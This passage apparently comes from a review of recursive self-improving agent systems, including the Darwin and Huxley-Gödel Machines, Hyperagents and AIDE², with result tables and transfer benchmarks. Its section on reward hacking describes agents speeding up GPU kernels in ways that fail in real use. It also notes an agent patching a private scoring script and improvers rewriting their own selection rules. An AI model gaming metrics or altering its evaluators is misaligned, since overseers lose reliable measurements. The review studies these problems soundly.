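With the frozen improver, scores rose at first but soon leveled off. On SWE-bench, only 32.5% of the agents it produced could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full DGM. This supports the assumption, since the later agents seem to have made better edits than their ancestor could. Three runs of the full DGM on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its advantage there is probably not luck. On SWE-bench, the full DGM cost about twice as much as the frozen version.

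The version of the DGM that always edited the best scorer did hardly better than the one with a frozen improver. That strategy should have worked well if a higher score always meant better self-editing. In the full DGM, two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. A low score can be bad luck on a small test, or a change may become useful only after a later one, so this result doesn't show that coding skill is irrelevant to self-improvement.

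Coding is also only part of self-improvement. In the DGM, o1 decides what to change, and the agents cannot alter the archive or the rule for choosing parents. A better coding agent therefore implements changes better, but is no better at deciding which ones are worth making.

The assumption should fail for a task such as writing poetry. An agent could write better poems by adding a list of verse forms to its prompt, which wouldn't help it edit Python. Its descendants might become excellent poets while the quality of their self-edits stayed the same, which is Yudkowsky's weak kind of self-improvement. An edit could even damage the agent's debugging tools without lowering its poetry score. The DGM would reject a child that could no longer edit code at all, but not one that had merely become worse at it. Zhang and colleagues chose coding because the tasks in some earlier systems did not always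 match the skills that self-improvement needed. (A later system, Hyperagents, tries to remove this dependence on coding.)

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

If scores are a poor guide, a search could judge agents by their descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which introduces a system of the same name (HGM). They first measured how well scores predict descendants' success in the DGM and in SICA, a similar system that always edits the best scorer. For each agent, they compared the best score any descendant reached with the number used to predict it.

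| Predictor | Correlation on SWE-bench | Correlation on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own score, in SICA | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Agent's own score, in the DGM | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| HGM's estimate from descendants | 0.778 | 0.626 |

A correlation of 1 means a straight line fits the data perfectly, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. An agent's own score accounts for about 8% to 20% of the variation in its best descendant's score. These correlations give more weight to predictions based on more tests. Without the weighting, HGM's estimate still predicts better, but its lead on SWE-bench is much smaller, with a correlation of 0.512 compared with 0.444 for SICA and 0.406 for the DGM.

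Part of the mismatch comes from how it is measured. An agent's descendants include all of its children's descendants, so its best descendant is always at least as good as theirs. The first agent in a successful run can therefore have the lowest score and the best descendant, which lowers the correlation even if every improvement in coding also improves self-editing. Small tests also add noise to the scores. The figures show that choosing parents by score is unreliable, but not how much coding skill itself contributes to self-editing.

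### Measuring a family instead of an agent

Biologists call an ancestor and all its descendants a clade. Wang and colleagues define an agent's clade metaproductivity as the expected performance of the best agent in its clade when the search ends:

$$\text{CMP}_\pi(\mathcal{T}, a) = E\left[\max_{a' \in C(\mathcal{T}_B, a)} U(a')\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the current family tree, $\pi$ is the search method, and $\mathcal{T}_B$ is the tree when the budget runs out. $C(\mathcal{T}_B, a)$ is the clade of agent $a$ in that final tree, and $U$ is the average success rate on the benchmark tasks. (This form assumes that the search can identify the agent with the highest $U$ at the end.)

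Nobody knows the final tree in advance, so HGM estimates the value from the tests it has already run:

$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed in the clade of } a}{\text{tests taken in the clade of } a}$$

For each agent, HGM draws a random success rate from a range that fits the record of the agent's clade, and then edits the agent with the highest draw. A clade with few tests has a wide range, so its agents can be chosen even if its estimate isn't the highest. The draws become less random towards the end of the search.

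The following made-up family has seven agents, each tested on 50 tasks. The first agent has two children, A and B, which each have two children of their own.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Own score | Estimate for its clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20 | 40% | 47% |
| A | 30 | 60% | 45% |
| A1, child of A | 20 | 40% | 40% |
| A2, child of A | 18 | 36% | 36% |
| B | 22 | 44% | 52% |
| B1, child of B | 27 | 54% | 54% |
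| B2, child of B | 29 | 58% | 58% |

A has the best score but the worst descendants. SICA would edit A again, while HGM would be most likely to edit B2, which has no descendants yet. The DGM would also be more likely to edit B2 than A, with weights of 0.69 and 0.24, because A already has two children. The DGM can therefore avoid repeatedly editing a high scorer with poor descendants, without measuring the quality of those descendants.

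Suppose there is time for one more edit. If A has another child, it will score 36% or 44%, so the best agent in A's clade will still be A, at 60%. If B2 has a child, it will score 54% or 66% with equal probability. The best agent in B's clade will then score 58% or 66%, an average of 62%, so the edit is better used on B's clade. If there were no time for another edit, A would be the right agent to keep.

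The estimate has two weaknesses. First, an agent without descendants is judged only by its own record, so HGM would also have ranked A above B before they had children. Second, the estimate is an average, while the true value depends on the best agent. If nine of an agent's children pass 20% of their tests and one passes 80%, testing them equally gives an average of 26%. HGM reduces this problem by testing promising agents more often. If the good child took 200 tests and the others took 10 each, the average would be 61%.

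HGM also decides separately whether to create an agent or test an existing one. It creates one whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. This allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800, so the system doesn't have to spend many tests on each new agent before returning to an older one.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Wang and colleagues prove that perfect knowledge of clade metaproductivity would be enough to implement a Gödel machine in a simplified setting. They assume that

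- only the final agent's performance on the tasks matters
- tests are repeatable, so the expected result doesn't depend on when they take place or what happened before
- the machine knows the utility function, and its proofs use up none of the budget
- each self-change uses exactly one unit of a fixed, known budget.

At each step, this machine has a parent and a child and must keep one of them to produce the next version. It can't return to a discarded agent, so its final agent must come from the clade of the one it keeps. The value of keeping an agent is therefore its clade metaproductivity, and the best choice is the agent with the higher value.

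The assumptions remove much of the original difficulty, since Schmidhuber's machine had only one run and had to account for the time it spent searching for proofs. The theorem also requires the true value, which nobody has. It doesn't show that the proportion of tests a clade has passed is close to that value, so HGM does not have the Gödel machine's guarantee.

### What HGM achieved

Wang and colleagues gave all three systems the same starting agent and up to 800 tests.

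| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot | Processor hours on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM's lead over the DGM on SWE-bench is two tasks out of 60, so the difference in final scores is weak evidence. SICA also ran into repeated errors on that benchmark before it had used half its tests. The time saving is much larger, but part of it comes from running edits and tests in parallel, which has nothing to do with metaproductivity.

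In a longer run with 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark, HGM raised an agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The final agent also solved 40.1% of the tasks from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, that were not among those 500. Its first ancestor solved 34.8% of them, and SWE-agent, a leading human-designed system using the same language model, solved 39.6%.

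### Metaproductivity still depends on the benchmark

Improving how an agent improves itself raises its clade metaproductivity only if this leads to higher scores before the budget runs out. Suppose one family of agents gains 2 points with every edit, while another spends its first five edits improving how it edits, without raising its score, and then gains 3 points per edit. The first family is ahead by 20 points to 15 after 10 edits, but behind by 40 to 45 after 20. The second family has the higher metaproductivity only if the search allows more than 15 edits, and HGM's estimate might lead it to neglect that family during the first five.

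The choice of tasks matters even with an unlimited budget, because $U$ measures only success on the benchmark. Suppose one family of agents improves on Polyglot by collecting advice about its six programming languages, while another gets better at learning an unfamiliar language from its manual. Polyglot has no unfamiliar languages, so the first family could have higher metaproductivity even though the second contains better learners. HGM considers the scores of an agent's descendants, not just the agent's own score, but it still selects for higher scores on the same benchmark.

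A later comparison gives some evidence that a large gain on one coding benchmark can bring almost no gain on another. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let HGM improve an agent on Polyglot, where its score rose from 50.8% to 77.9%. They then tested the agent on other coding benchmarks without further changes. On SWE-bench Pro, which has harder problems in larger software projects, it scored 13.3%, compared with 16.7% for the starting agent. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it scored 43.3%, compared with 41.7% at the start. The differences on these two SWE-bench benchmarks are small enough to be chance.

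The paper's own system, the Mendel Gödel Machine, keeps HGM's way of choosing parents but gives the improver more evidence. HGM bases each edit on one failed attempt. The new system can also compare an agent's attempts at two tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task, which makes it easier to distinguish a general weakness from a one-off failure. It reached 93.2% on Polyglot with the same number of tests and edits, and the resulting agent scored 26.7% on SWE-bench Pro and 55.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual. Better evidence for each edit seems to have produced more general coding improvements, even though the selection score still came from Polyglot. The paper also warns that a stronger coding specialist with weaker general reasoning may be worse at self-improvement, because an agent has to work out why an attempt failed before it can fix the cause.

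Developers could make the search favour families of good learners by scoring each descendant in $U$ on how well it does on a newly drawn task after a fixed amount of practice. This would take a lot of computation, as would certifying better learning with the statistical gate of Wu and colleagues, because each test in either case would require a learning run.

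## Can a system improve its own method of improvement?

A system can improve its own method of improvement, at least in the code around a fixed language model. The best evidence comes from Hyperagents, whose improver rewrote itself while working on paper reviews and robots. It then did far better than the original improver at building a grader for olympiad mathematics. In the AIDE² experiment, Srikanth and colleagues let an agent rewrite a research agent, which became much better at research. It is unclear whether the research agent also became better at rewriting research agents.

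### Better action, better teaching and better self-revision

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) sets out what an experiment has to compare before anyone can call a gain recursive. Its example is a robot arm that keeps missing a grasp.

The robot *acts* better if it grasps more reliably on the same test. A learning procedure decides which of the robot's attempts to learn from, how to score them and how to turn them into updates. A new procedure *teaches* better if, on the same budget, identical robots learn more from it than from the old one. Suppose the old procedure counted a slipping grasp as a success. Correcting that mistake would improve the teaching, but the improver that made the correction might be no better at finding the next mistake. The improver gets better at *self-revision* only if it learns from its repairs and uses that knowledge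 to produce a better version of itself.

Luo and colleagues express this last claim as two inequalities. Let $I^K$ be an improver with knowledge $K$, where $K_0$ is what it knew before some earlier repairs and $K_1$ is what it knows after them. Given a set of new failures $F$, it writes a learning procedure, and $J$ is the success rate of a standard robot trained with that procedure. The knowledge must first make the improver better:

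$$J(I^{K_1}(F)) > J(I^{K_0}(F))$$

The improver then revises itself, using fresh repair records $H$. Write $\rho_K(I, H)$ for the new version when the revision draws on knowledge $K$. It has to satisfy

$$J(\rho_{K_1}(I^{K_1}, H)(F)) > \max\left\{J(I^{K_1}(F)),\; J(\rho_{K_0}(I^{K_1}, H)(F))\right\}$$

The new version must therefore beat both its parent and a version that the same parent would have produced without the acquired knowledge.

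For example, suppose the original improver's procedures train robots to 60% success and the updated improver's procedures train them to 66%, so the first condition holds. The updated improver then revises itself, and the result reaches 70%. If a revision made without the acquired knowledge also reaches 70%, the second condition fails, because the extra round alone explains the gain. If that revision reaches only 67%, the second condition holds, and the knowledge accounts for three of the four percentage points gained.

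A simpler test compares a system that revises its improver with one that keeps the original throughout, as in the frozen-improver version of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM). This can show that revising the improver helps, but not which piece of knowledge made the difference. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) adds the practical condition that a system has adopted a new method only if that method governs its later attempts to improve.

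Luo and colleagues found no robot experiment that isolates either part of better self-revision. The closest evidence comes from software, where changes are easy to test.

### How Hyperagents works

In the DGM, the agents could not edit the step that decided what to change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, moved that step into the editable program. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the task, and an improver, which edits the program, including its own code. A hyperagent that judges research papers can therefore get better at editing code, even though judging papers gives it no practice at editing code.

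Both parts start out simple. The task agent sends the task to a language model once and returns the answer. The improver receives the location of the code, the earlier results and the number of rounds left, with a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code. It can then change its prompts, tools, memory and sequence of steps, but it cannot change the language model, the tasks, the scoring or the rule for choosing parents. Liu and colleagues likewise note that, in such systems generally, an editable improver does not imply editable rules for evaluating and accepting changes.

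Zhang and colleagues ran the system on two jobs at once. One was to predict whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper. The other was to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the search the robot had to walk forward, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible, which it does best by jumping. These are the median test scores from five runs of 100 rounds:

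| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Original improver makes every edit | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Keeps only the latest agent | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| DGM, adapted by hand to these jobs | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The comparison with the original improver matters most because both versions had the same language model and the same number of rounds, so the difference comes from letting the improver change. That difference is statistically significant on both jobs, but the lead over the hand-adapted DGM is not. Self-revision therefore roughly matched what people achieved by redesigning the improver for each job.

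Making the improver editable brought no clear advantage on the Polyglot programming exercises, where the DGM's agents already practise the coding skill that self-editing needs. Hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the DGM's.

### Improvement@k and the move to mathematics

To measure an improver separately from the agents it produces, Zhang and colleagues define improvement@k. They freeze an improver $M$, give it a task agent $A$, and let it create up to $k$ new task agents from $A$ and its descendants. The measure is the gain in test score from $A$ to the best of them:

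$$\text{imp@}k(M, A) = S_{\text{test}}(A^*) - S_{\text{test}}(A), \qquad A^* = \underset{A' \in \{A, A^1, \dots, A^k\}}{\arg\max}\; S_{\text{val}}(A')$$

$S_{\text{val}}$ is the score on separate validation tasks. This score determines which agent is chosen as the best, so an agent can't be chosen because of a lucky test result. If the starting agent scores 0.10 on the test and the chosen agent scores 0.45, improvement@k is 0.35.

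When the field is new to the improver, this comes close to measuring general learning ability, because the $k$ attempts give the improver only limited experience with a task nobody prepared it for. The measure also matches Chollet's distinction between a skill program and the system that produces it, since the finished task agent has the skill and the improver does the learning.

Zhang and colleagues used the grading of olympiad mathematics as the new field. A grader reads a problem, a proposed solution, a reference solution and marking guidelines, and chooses one of four grades. Its score is the share of its grades that match those of human experts. From each of the five earlier runs, they took the hyperagent whose descendants had improved the most, giving less credit to gains that took more steps. This resembles selection by metaproductivity. They then froze each one's improver and gave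 it 50 attempts.

| Carried over from the earlier runs | Improvement@50 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Improver only | 0.620 |
| Task agent and improver | 0.630 |
| Both, from the hand-adapted DGM | 0.0 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the improver. The 95% interval for the improver alone is 0.550 to 0.660, while the result for the task agent alone is uncertain, with an interval of 0 to 0.560. The original and evolved improvers started with the same task agent, and the evolved one produced a much better grader, which is good evidence of better teaching in Luo and colleagues' terms.

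The evolved improvers had acquired tools that could help in almost any field. One kept a table of scores across generations and calculated whether recent versions were doing better than older ones. Another kept written notes. According to the notes from one run, version 55 of the paper reviewer was 63% accurate but too harsh, and version 66 had fallen to 52% because it accepted 94% of papers. The improver concluded that an earlier change had gone too far, and wrote explicit criteria for rejection. An improver also added a check for reviewers that give nearly everything the same verdict. Unlike knowledge about papers and robots, these tools could carry over to other fields because they are methods for learning from failed attempts.

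### How much of the gain is real?

The starting scores of zero exaggerate the improvement. The starting grader's answers were not in the required format, so they counted as wrong regardless of the model's judgment of the solution. Once an improver fixed the format, the model's existing ability to grade mathematics began to count. The 0.630 therefore reflects both a simple repair and any real improvement in grading. The original improver usually failed to make even that repair in 50 attempts, so the evolved one was clearly better, but 0.630 is a poor measure of how much better.

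A further test started with ProofAutoGrader, a working grader that people wrote for this benchmark. It scored 0.670 on the test tasks, and the best new version after 200 rounds with an evolved improver scored 0.700. On the full benchmark, which includes the tasks used to develop the new version, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. Most of the gain came from solutions that deserved one of the two middle grades. ProofAutoGrader had often marked these as entirely right or entirely wrong. The gain of about four points is probably a better guide to what the improver adds when the grader already works.

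Zhang and colleagues also tested whether improvements accumulate from one field to the next. They ran both the evolved and the original hyperagents on mathematics grading for 200 rounds, this time with improvers that could keep changing themselves. The evolved ones reached 0.640 and the original ones 0.610, a statistically insignificant difference. The evolved improver had already reached 0.630 after 50 rounds with its code frozen. Earlier self-improvement thus gave the system a head start in the new field, but these runs don't show that it raised its final score.

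Some of the head start may have come from extra computation. Zhang and colleagues limited the number of rounds, but an evolved hyperagent could call the language model more often within a round, up to a time limit. They report that improvement levels off within a few hundred rounds, and suggest the fixed tasks and scoring may be the cause.

In a separate experiment, hyperagents could rewrite the rule for choosing which agent to edit next. The choice was random at first, but in every run the hyperagents soon replaced the rule with a version of a well-known formula that favours agents with high scores and agents the search has rarely tried. The average test score across the two jobs was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the rewritten rules and 0.532 with the rule that people had designed. The differences are not significant, and they give no sign that the rewritten rules were better than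 the human-designed one.

### AIDE²: two loops and a hidden grade

AIDE² works on different kinds of research problems. In the inner loop, a research agent receives code and a public score to improve. It might have to train a better model, find a faster method for a scheduling puzzle, or improve another agent's prompts and memory. It tries one change after another until it has spent a fixed dollar budget, then submits one solution. A separate program scores that solution on private data. The research agent's grade is its average private score across all tasks.

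In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, and rewrites the best one. The new version attempts all the tasks and replaces the old one only if it gets a higher grade.

The research agent can't see the grade, but the agent that rewrites the research agent can. Hiding the grade from the research agent protects against solutions that fit only the public data. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites had beaten the best version so far on the public scores. A system that selected by public score would have chosen them, even though their solutions did worse on new data. Because the budget is fixed, a version also can't raise its grade by spending more.

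This grade is closer to a measure of learning than an ordinary coding benchmark score, because each task starts afresh and the agent's result depends on how well it uses feedback from a limited number of attempts. But every version is tested on the same tasks, so selection could still favour tricks that suit those tasks.

In the main run, which lasted eight days, the system accepted seven of the 99 proposed rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. In two more complete runs, it accepted two and four rewrites. A research agent that people at Weco AI had developed over two years scored 0.749. That agent also did all the rewriting in the main run. By the criteria of Luo and colleagues, the main run was therefore a fixed improver repeatedly improving another agent, which can show better action but not better self-revision.

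The starting agent always built on its best solution so far and read the whole history of its attempts before each new one. The final version divides its effort among five styles of solution, such as cautious edits and complete rewrites. Every five steps, it tries to improve its best solution in a different style. It also reads a short summary instead of the full history, and adds reminders of common errors when at least 15% of its attempts have crashed. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically 7 to 50 times shorter than the starting agent's, depending on the benchmark. Shorter prompts cost less, which allowed more attempts and accounts for part of the gain.

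### Results on tasks outside the loop

Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had not been used to choose the rewrites. The figures after ± are standard errors.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, optimisation contests | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench, machine-learning contests | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
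| FML-Bench, machine-learning research | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2, weather forecasting | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on every benchmark. Its lead over the human-built agent was clear on ALE-Bench, small on MLE-Bench and negligible on FML-Bench.

The weather task is the most interesting of the four benchmarks because the other three resemble the tasks used for selection. The agents had to improve the part of a forecasting model that solves the equations of atmospheric physics. The final agent found the same family of changes to the numerical method in all three of its attempts, while the starting agent and the human-built agent each found a comparable solution at most once. The gain was therefore largely in reliability, since the other agents could sometimes reach a similar solution. This result comes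 from a single task that still involved changing code to raise a number, so it is not evidence about research that can't be scored automatically.

Later versions were not always better. The version accepted at step 47 did slightly better than the final one on MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2, although the differences are within the margin of error. The last two accepted rewrites raised the selection score but did not clearly improve results on those benchmarks.

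### Less reward hacking

Reward hacking fell in this experiment, although selecting agents by score might be expected to make them better at it. Srikanth and colleagues asked the agents to speed up GPU kernels, small programs that carry out single operations on a graphics processor. The agents could see only how fast a kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put each kernel into the code for training a complete model. They counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster by itself but then either crashed during training or lost more than half of its speed advantage.

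The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% for the final agent. The human-built agent's rate was 39%. There were only 38 cases, so the count fell from about 21 to 12. The definition also doesn't distinguish a deliberate trick from a kernel that simply performs badly in realistic use.

Kernels were not among the tasks used for selection, so selection did not directly reward improvement on them. The hidden grade probably helped, because it tended to eliminate versions that did well only on public scores. Each of the final agent's requests for code also includes a reminder that private data will decide the score and that robust solutions are preferable. Srikanth and colleagues did not establish which rewrites caused the change, but they could rule out one safeguard, a penalty for suspiciously high scores, because it never changed the ranking of solutions.

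One of the accepted changes affected scoring. A task's private scoring script crashed whenever a test case failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented the crash. The patch was a sensible repair, but an agent able to make it might also have been able to make a dishonest one. The statistical gate of Wu and colleagues rules out this kind of access.

### The ignition test

Self-improvement speeds up only if each new agent is better at producing improvements than the agent that produced it. Srikanth and colleagues tested this with an "ignition test". They ran two groups of three 50-step runs, all starting with the research agent from step 47 as the one to improve. In one group that agent did the rewriting itself, and in the other the human-built agent did.

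The final grades averaged 0.780 when the agent rewrote itself and 0.782 when the human-built agent did the work. Srikanth and colleagues elsewhere treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 between two versions as noise, so this gap is too small to count as a difference. The self-rewriting group reached its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the other group. That might be a real gain in efficiency, but with three runs in each group they consider the result inconclusive. A decisive test would need many more runs and held-out tests of every final agent, which they could not afford.

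No clear advantage appeared, even though the agent from step 47 was already ahead of the human-built one on ALE-Bench, MLE-Bench and weather forecasting. Improving other agents was also one of the three kinds of task used to select it. If being better at research always made an agent better at revising itself, an advantage would probably have appeared here.

The advantage may exist but be too small for three runs to detect. Both groups may have come close to the highest grade possible with this set of tasks and this language model, since the main run also ended at 0.778. The agent's new habits may suit one loop better than the other, because selection favoured ways of making many quick attempts, while each rewrite in the outer loop took about two hours on average, mostly for testing. The ignition test therefore neither supports nor rules out self-revision that speeds up.

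### Other comparisons between improvers

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Working on the same system with the same budget, the original improver added 4.9 points and a rewritten one added 7.2. Both then ran for several more rounds. The rewritten improver made larger gains and reached a higher level, but by the fifth round the gains had shrunk to 0.7 points for the original and 1.4 for the rewritten one. The initial comparison covers only one system and one budget.

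Luo and colleagues describe a similar test of a system called SpecRSI, which trains its improver on records of completed searches. From the same starting point, the updated improver added 6.9 percentage points and the original 5.7. They also describe VERSE, whose improver can revise its own prompts, tools and notes. On held-out programming tasks, VERSE scored 41.05% when it could both revise its improver and run code to check the revisions. It scored 39.81% with the checks alone and 39.20% with a fixed improver. When VERSE revised its improver without these checks, it never beat the starting version on the validation tasks. Each kind of run was done only once, so the small differences are weak evidence, but the failure without checks fits EURISKO's trouble rewriting its own control code.

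An improver can also become narrow by storing facts about the tasks it has practised on. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) guards against this by restricting what an improver may write into its own instructions. An automatic check rejects any new version of the instructions that contains numbers or the names of tasks, mentions the held-out tests, or tells the system to weaken a check. The rules are crude, but they push the improver towards advice that could apply to other tasks.

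### What frozen weights leave out

Neither Hyperagents nor AIDE² changed the weights of a language model. Hyperagents used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to edit itself, and AIDE² used Claude Opus 4.7 to rewrite a research agent that ran on Gemini 3 Flash. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) treats changes to the model and changes to the code around it as separate kinds of self-improvement, and these experiments are evidence only about changes to the code. Freezing the model makes the results easier to interpret, because none of the gain can come from a better model.

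It also limits how far the improvement can go, because everything the system learns has to fit into code, prompts and stored notes. The improver uses the same model in every round to work out why attempts failed. Better notes and checks can help that model use its abilities more fully, but they can't give it understanding that it lacks no matter how the code uses it. The model also mattered in an older system called STOP, a program that rewrote itself. According to Luo and colleagues, STOP became better at improving other programs when it used GPT-4 and worse when it used weaker models.

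The value of a better harness also depends on the model inside it. Srikanth and colleagues ran the starting and final versions of their research agent with two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and a larger budget. On ALE-Bench, the final version with Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858, higher than the starting version with Fable 5, which scored 1,796. But on MLE-Bench, switching Fable 5 from the starting version to the final one made no measurable difference. Some of what a system learns about managing a weak model may be of little use once developers switch to a stronger one.

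The experiments provide even less evidence about a system that improves the training of its own successor. AIDE² took about two hours to try out a new harness. If each of its 99 proposals had required a week of training, one after another, the run would have taken almost two years. Better self-revision would also be harder to demonstrate. Luo and colleagues require a version of the improver without its acquired knowledge, which researchers can produce by deleting its notes and leaving the rest intact. But if the knowledge is in the weights, restoring the old weights changes the whole improver, and Luo and colleagues leave open how to design a fair comparison.

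## Do the gains carry over to unfamiliar tasks, and can developers direct them?

Gains from self-improvement usually carry over to new examples of the task a system practised on, but much less reliably to other tasks. Developers can make broader gains more likely through their choice of tasks, evaluators and rules for keeping changes, but none of the methods tried so far rules out changes that improve only narrow task performance.

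### Five levels of transfer

*SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how far gains carry over by letting self-improving systems practise on one game and then testing them on others. Two of the six games mainly require planning (running a farm and fighting with a deck of cards). Two require reasoning (locating hidden mines and working out the rules of a quest from demonstrations), and two require exploration (collecting resources in Minecraft and steering a ball through a maze).

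None of the three systems changes the language model's weights. ACE collects written advice, AHE rewrites prompts, tools and code, and Hyperagents can also rewrite its own improver. Pairing each system with each of six games gives 18 combinations.

| Level | What the test uses | Pairs that improved |
|---|---|---|
| G0 | A task from practice, replayed later | 10 of 18 |
| G1 | New tasks from the same game | 16 of 18 |
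| G2 | Harder tasks from the same game | 14 of 18 |
| G3 | Another game in the same category | 9 of 18 |
| G4 | A game in a different category | 5 of 8, Hyperagents only |

The size of a gain is the share of the remaining gap that the system closes:

$$\text{HCI} = \frac{s_a - s_b}{s_r - s_b}$$

Here $s_b$ is the average score before practice, $s_a$ is the score after it, and $s_r$ is a reference score. ACE's score on new minefields rose from 0.134 to 0.316. The reference is a perfect score of 1, so ACE closed 21% of the gap.

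These percentages can mislead. On the farm game, the published figures imply a reference score of about 1.18, which is only the best score any system reached by practising there. Hyperagents closed "100%" of the gap by going from 1.048 to 1.179. A small gap also makes a moderate loss look enormous. For example, AHE's −179% on replayed Minecraft tasks was a fall from 0.90 to 0.73.

The eight declines on replayed tasks are weaker evidence of forgetting than they seem. The "before" score for a replayed task comes from the agent when it first encountered the task, partway through practice. The other levels compare the finished agent with the original one, so they measure the effect of the whole run.

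Skills transferred between similar games in only one direction. Practising the quest game made all three systems better at finding mines, while practising on minefields made all three slightly worse at quests. After practising quests, Hyperagents got slightly worse at new quests (0.100 to 0.085), but its minefield score tripled from 0.086 to 0.264, a gain that a developer who tested only quests would have missed. Practising on minefields directly raised the minefield score only to 0.205.

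Some gains also carried over from one category to another. Hyperagents improved more at both reasoning games after practicing on the farm game than after practicing on the reasoning games themselves. But the Minecraft and maze tests each contain only five fixed tasks, so the results for those two games are imprecise.

Hyperagents kept no changes to its own improver in these runs, though it could have. The results therefore show how far gains in task-solving carry over, not gains in self-revision. In a separate trial on the card game, a variant explicitly allowed to revise its improver scored 1.326, compared with 1.207 when the improver stayed fixed.

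### Small and uneven gains in science

Games have clear rules, so transfer might look different in research. *RecurSciBench* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested four self-improving systems on data from physics, chemistry, the life sciences, and earth and space sciences. Each system practised separately on six sets of tasks, producing 24 evolved versions. The researchers froze each version and compared it with the original system on 20 new modelling tasks.

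Each task has a reference solution. If its error is $e_{\text{ref}}$ and the agent's error is $e$, the agent scores

$$q = \frac{e_{\text{ref}}}{e_{\text{ref}} + e}$$

An agent that matches the reference gets 0.5, and a perfect answer gets 1. If the reference has an error of 10 and the agent has an error of 8, the score is about 0.56.

The overall changes ranged from −3.34% to +2.62%, and half were negative. Every evolved version did worse than the original on at least 8 of the 20 tasks. The system EvoScientist improved overall after all six kinds of practice, while SIA-H declined after all six.

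Most of this may be noise. Going by the published standard errors, none of the 24 changes in average score is larger than twice its own standard error. If practice had no effect, about half the tasks would get worse by chance, and the number that did ranged from 8 to 13. So the benchmark gives little evidence that practice did broad harm, and it shows no broad improvement.

The individual cases are more informative because they show how a particular lesson helped or hurt. During practice, Hyperagents found that its validation scores were too optimistic, so it wrote itself a rule to submit the simplest model whenever several were nearly tied. One new task was to estimate the flow of carbon dioxide over a year from that year's weather, using three earlier years as training data. The candidates looked nearly tied because there was so little data to validate on. Two of the three runs therefore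 submitted a historical average that ignored the weather, and the third blended that average with a weather model. All three scored below every run of the original agent.

EvoScientist learned a lesson from chemistry that worked better, which was to validate its models the way the final test would score them. It was then given a physics task that required predicting the later part of a mechanical test. Its three runs checked how well each model predicted later data from earlier data, and all three beat every run of the original agent. Its average chemistry score did not change.

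Both lessons are general in form, since neither mentions a particular dataset. The rule about simple models failed because Hyperagents kept it without the conditions that made it good advice.

### Telling a system to become generally better

Developers could simply ask for general improvement. Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Env*, gave a small language model, Qwen3.8-27B, a minimal harness and up to 30 hours to improve itself. It could change its harness, train its own weights or do both, and each new version took over the work. In one run, the instructions were to improve its capabilities while avoiding losses in those it already had. The system had to choose a direction and write its own tests. Other runs set a broad but narrower goal. These are the final scores, in per cent:

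| Goal | GPQA Diamond (science) | AIME 2026 (mathematics) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computer tasks) | SimpleQA (facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 65.2 | 53.3 | 12.4 | 82.0 |
| General improvement | 73.2 | 56.7 | 9.0 | 77.2 |
| Reasoning | 69.2 | 53.3 | 6.7 | 80.0 |
| Tool use | 70.2 | 70.0 | 14.6 | 80.0 |
| Knowledge | 53.0 | 66.7 | 5.6 | 88.0 |

The system with the general goal got better at science questions but worse at recalling facts and carrying out computer tasks. Averaged over the four tests, it gained 0.8 points, while the system with the tool-use goal gained 5.5. Most of that larger gain came from solving five more of the 30 AIME problems, and each goal was run only once, so the ranking could easily change. Still, the results don't suggest that a general goal produced more general ability than a specific one.

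In three further runs, the system could request its score on a named benchmark. This helped with AIME (60.0%) and Terminal-Bench (18.0%), but in the SimpleQA run, the SimpleQA score fell to 65.6%. The drop was possible because Qu and colleagues required only that a new version be valid and able to run, so the system could replace itself with a worse version even after receiving a low score.

Stronger improvers did not reliably help either. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same general goal, made the small system worse on all four tests, though it stopped after little more than an hour. GPT-6 Astra raised two of the scores and lowered the other two.

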